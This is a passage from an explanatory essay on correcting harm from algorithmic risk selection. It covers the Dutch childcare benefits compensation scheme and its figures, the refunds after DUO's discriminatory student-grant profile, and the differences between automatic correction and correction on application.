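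What officials did after selection did the most to ruin families. They could stop the benefit and reclaim whole years of it, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. They also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred those parents from repaying in instalments.

The government's compensation scheme therefore didn't re-run the model. According to a ministry letter of July 2026, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), assessors who want to establish that officials were biased against a parent look for five things:

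- officials stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- they asked for far too many documents
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
- they did not ask again when information was missing
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

A high risk score is not on the list. A parent whom staff picked at random and then treated in this way could qualify, but a parent whom the model wrongly flagged and staff treated properly would not qualify on this ground.

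Parents had to apply by the end of 2023. Each application got a quick first check and then a full assessment, in which a caseworker reviewed the records year by year and heard the parent's account. The Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), lists 69,577 applications and 69,218 completed assessments by the end of 2025. The second figure includes 9,062 people who chose not to have a full assessment. The government recognised 43,753 parents as victims.

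Compensation includes 25% of the amount a parent lost, for financial damage, and €500 for every half-year that the problems lasted, for distress. A parent who lost €8,000 and had problems for 12 years would get €2,000 and €12,000. Even with the lost €8,000 added, that makes only €22,000, so the scheme's minimum payment of €30,000 would apply. Most parents received that minimum:

| Amount awarded | Parents |
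|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

The average payment was about €40,400. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, but the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, according to ministerial answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The operation also pays off debts and supports children and former partners, and its staff reached the equivalent of 2,320 full-time employees in January 2025.

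The first check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. The ministry's figures imply that about 35,000 people went on to a full assessment after failing the first check, so roughly 42% of them were victims. Another 5,286 people gave up after the first refusal. If they had succeeded at the same rate, about 2,200 more parents would have received compensation. The true number is probably lower, since people with weak claims had more reason to give up, but a look-back can still lose victims after they come forward.

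### Claims still open

At the end of 2025, after the assessments had been completed, 8,703 objections were still waiting for a decision. Of the objections already decided, 37% had succeeded at least in part, usually because the calculation was wrong or because assessors had left out a year. Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times.

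Parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation, for example because they lost a job or a home, can claim more. Over 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in all. In February 2026, the ministry explained in an earlier *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* that a committee that calculates each parent's actual loss could handle about 900 cases a year and had 9,000 in its queue. At that rate, the committee would have needed ten years to clear the queue.

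The government therefore steers parents towards two faster routes that pay fixed amounts for typical kinds of harm. On these routes, parents usually don't have to show that having to repay benefits caused the harm. Parents who want an exact calculation have to show that it plausibly did, and the ministry expects many of them to receive less.

The faster routes are slow too. The foundation SGH, which most parents prefer, was closing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 but needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The government had promised every eligible parent a proposal by the end of 2027. In October it told parliament that objections and damage claims were both making that target harder to meet, according to Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).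 Two days later, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was not expected to meet the target and that each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

New groups may also gain rights. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children, according to parliamentary questions from van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

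Others think the scheme has paid too many people. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute is over whether the tax authority asked parents for information before it stopped their benefits. Assessors could recognise a parent as a victim partly because the authority couldn't prove that it had asked, but dispatch records suggest that it wrote to many of the parents.

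The ministry called the report incorrect and incomplete. It argues that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that many parents qualified for several reasons. Identifying who qualified only because of the missing letters would mean repeating every full assessment, which the ministry refuses to do. So the 20,000 is not an established count of wrong payments, but the ministry can't show how many there were either. Like the benefits office with 1,000 lost files, the government had to decide who should bear the burden of missing evidence. It took on that burden itself, whereas the American kidney order left it with the patients.

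### Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. Students scored higher if they were young, were in vocational education, or had registered an address close to their parents' home. Staff chose cases from the high scorers, and inspectors visited the address. Students who did not seem to live there had to repay the extra grant and could be fined.

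The profile did not use ethnic origin. But in 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students lawyers were defending in these cases had a migration background, and DUO stopped using the profile.

DUO had no data on students' origin, so the nonprofit Algorithm Audit combined DUO's records with aggregated figures from the national statistics office. Among the more than 250,000 students analyzed, those with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores and been selected for checks more often than those of Dutch origin. The inputs had acted as proxies, much as past spending did in the American care-management algorithm.

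An audit like this is most useful if it compares groups at every stage. A hypothetical example shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| High risk score | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Staff choose for a visit | 200 (20% of those) | 600 (30% of those) |
| Inspectors find a violation | 100 (50% of those) | 300 (50% of those) |

Students in group B are three times as likely to be punished. The profile doubles their risk, and the staff's choices increase it by a further 50%. Visits find violations equally often in both groups, so an auditor who looked only at that stage would see nothing wrong. These equal rates don't justify the selection either, because nobody knows how many of the students who weren't visited also broke the rules.

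In March 2024 the government acknowledged that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and apologised. That November it announced that it would return fines and reclaimed grants to more than 10,000 current and former students, and set aside €61 million, or about €6,000 each. It reasoned that DUO could not rely on evidence it had obtained through discriminatory selection.

This spared DUO the hardest part of reviewing old cases, which is working out where each student had lived years earlier. That would often have been impossible. The drawback is that some students who did break the rules also get their money back. Students whom inspectors cleared had no fine to recover, although the same profile had selected them for a visit.

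### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

In the two Dutch cases, the model influenced whom officials checked, and other rules determined what consequences a check could have. One can separate the harm caused by the model from the harm caused by those rules by asking what would have happened if officials had selected the same number of people at random.

Suppose an authority checks 2,000 parents chosen at random, and 10% of them have made a mistake worth €500. If the rules let it reclaim the whole year's benefit of €10,000, it takes €2 million from 200 families. If it can reclaim only the amount of the mistake, it takes €100,000. Now suppose the authority selects the 2,000 parents with a model instead, and 30% of them have made such a mistake. If it can still reclaim the whole year's benefit, the more accurate selection triples the harm, because the authority takes €6 million from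 600 families.

The authority needed both to make the model fairer and to change the rule on reclaims. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly between parents of Dutch and foreign origin, which matters in itself, but families would still have lost a year's benefit over a small mistake. Changing the rule would have helped both groups, but parents of foreign origin would still have been more likely to face a check.

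In the kidney case, the formula itself gave wrong estimates of patients' health, and because of the cut-off of 20, that error made patients lose waiting time. Removing the race term was therefore the right correction. After that, the main obstacle for many patients was having to provide an old test result.

The distinction also determines who belongs in the look-back. If the selection was at fault, as at DUO, reviewers need a list of everyone the model selected. If the treatment afterwards was at fault, the list must also include people staff picked by hand or at random, who won't be in the model's logs.

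### Automatic correction and correction on application

| | Kidney waiting list | Childcare benefits | Student grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act first | The transplant centre | The parent | The agency |
| Evidence | An old test result | Official records and the parent's account | The agency's record of the check and penalty |
| Who was missed | Patients without records, never referred or already dead | Parents who never applied or gave up | Students who were checked but not punished |

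Correcting decisions only for people who apply tends to miss those with the least time, money or trust in the institution, who may be the same people the model treated worst. Suppose a model harmed 1,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, and 60% of those harmed in A apply but only 30% in B. Each group then receives 600 remedies, but 400 of the people harmed in A and 1,400 in B get nothing.

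Nobody knows how many Dutch parents never applied for compensation. Of those who did, 33 were still waiting for a full assessment in March 2026 because the compensation office couldn't reach them, despite repeated calls and letters.

An automatic correction avoids this if the institution knows whom it harmed, can still find them and can calculate what it owes from its own records. DUO's refunds came close to meeting these conditions. The kidney order was automatic in that centres had to act first, but it depended on records that many centres didn't have. The authority's files on the Dutch parents were often incomplete, and would not have shown who had lost a home or a marriage. Asking parents for their own accounts was slow, but it provided facts that were missing from the records.

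An institution can combine the two by correcting every case it can settle from its records and inviting everyone else to apply. Under the kidney order, centres can request extra time even after the deadline, so a patient who finds an old test result can still use it.
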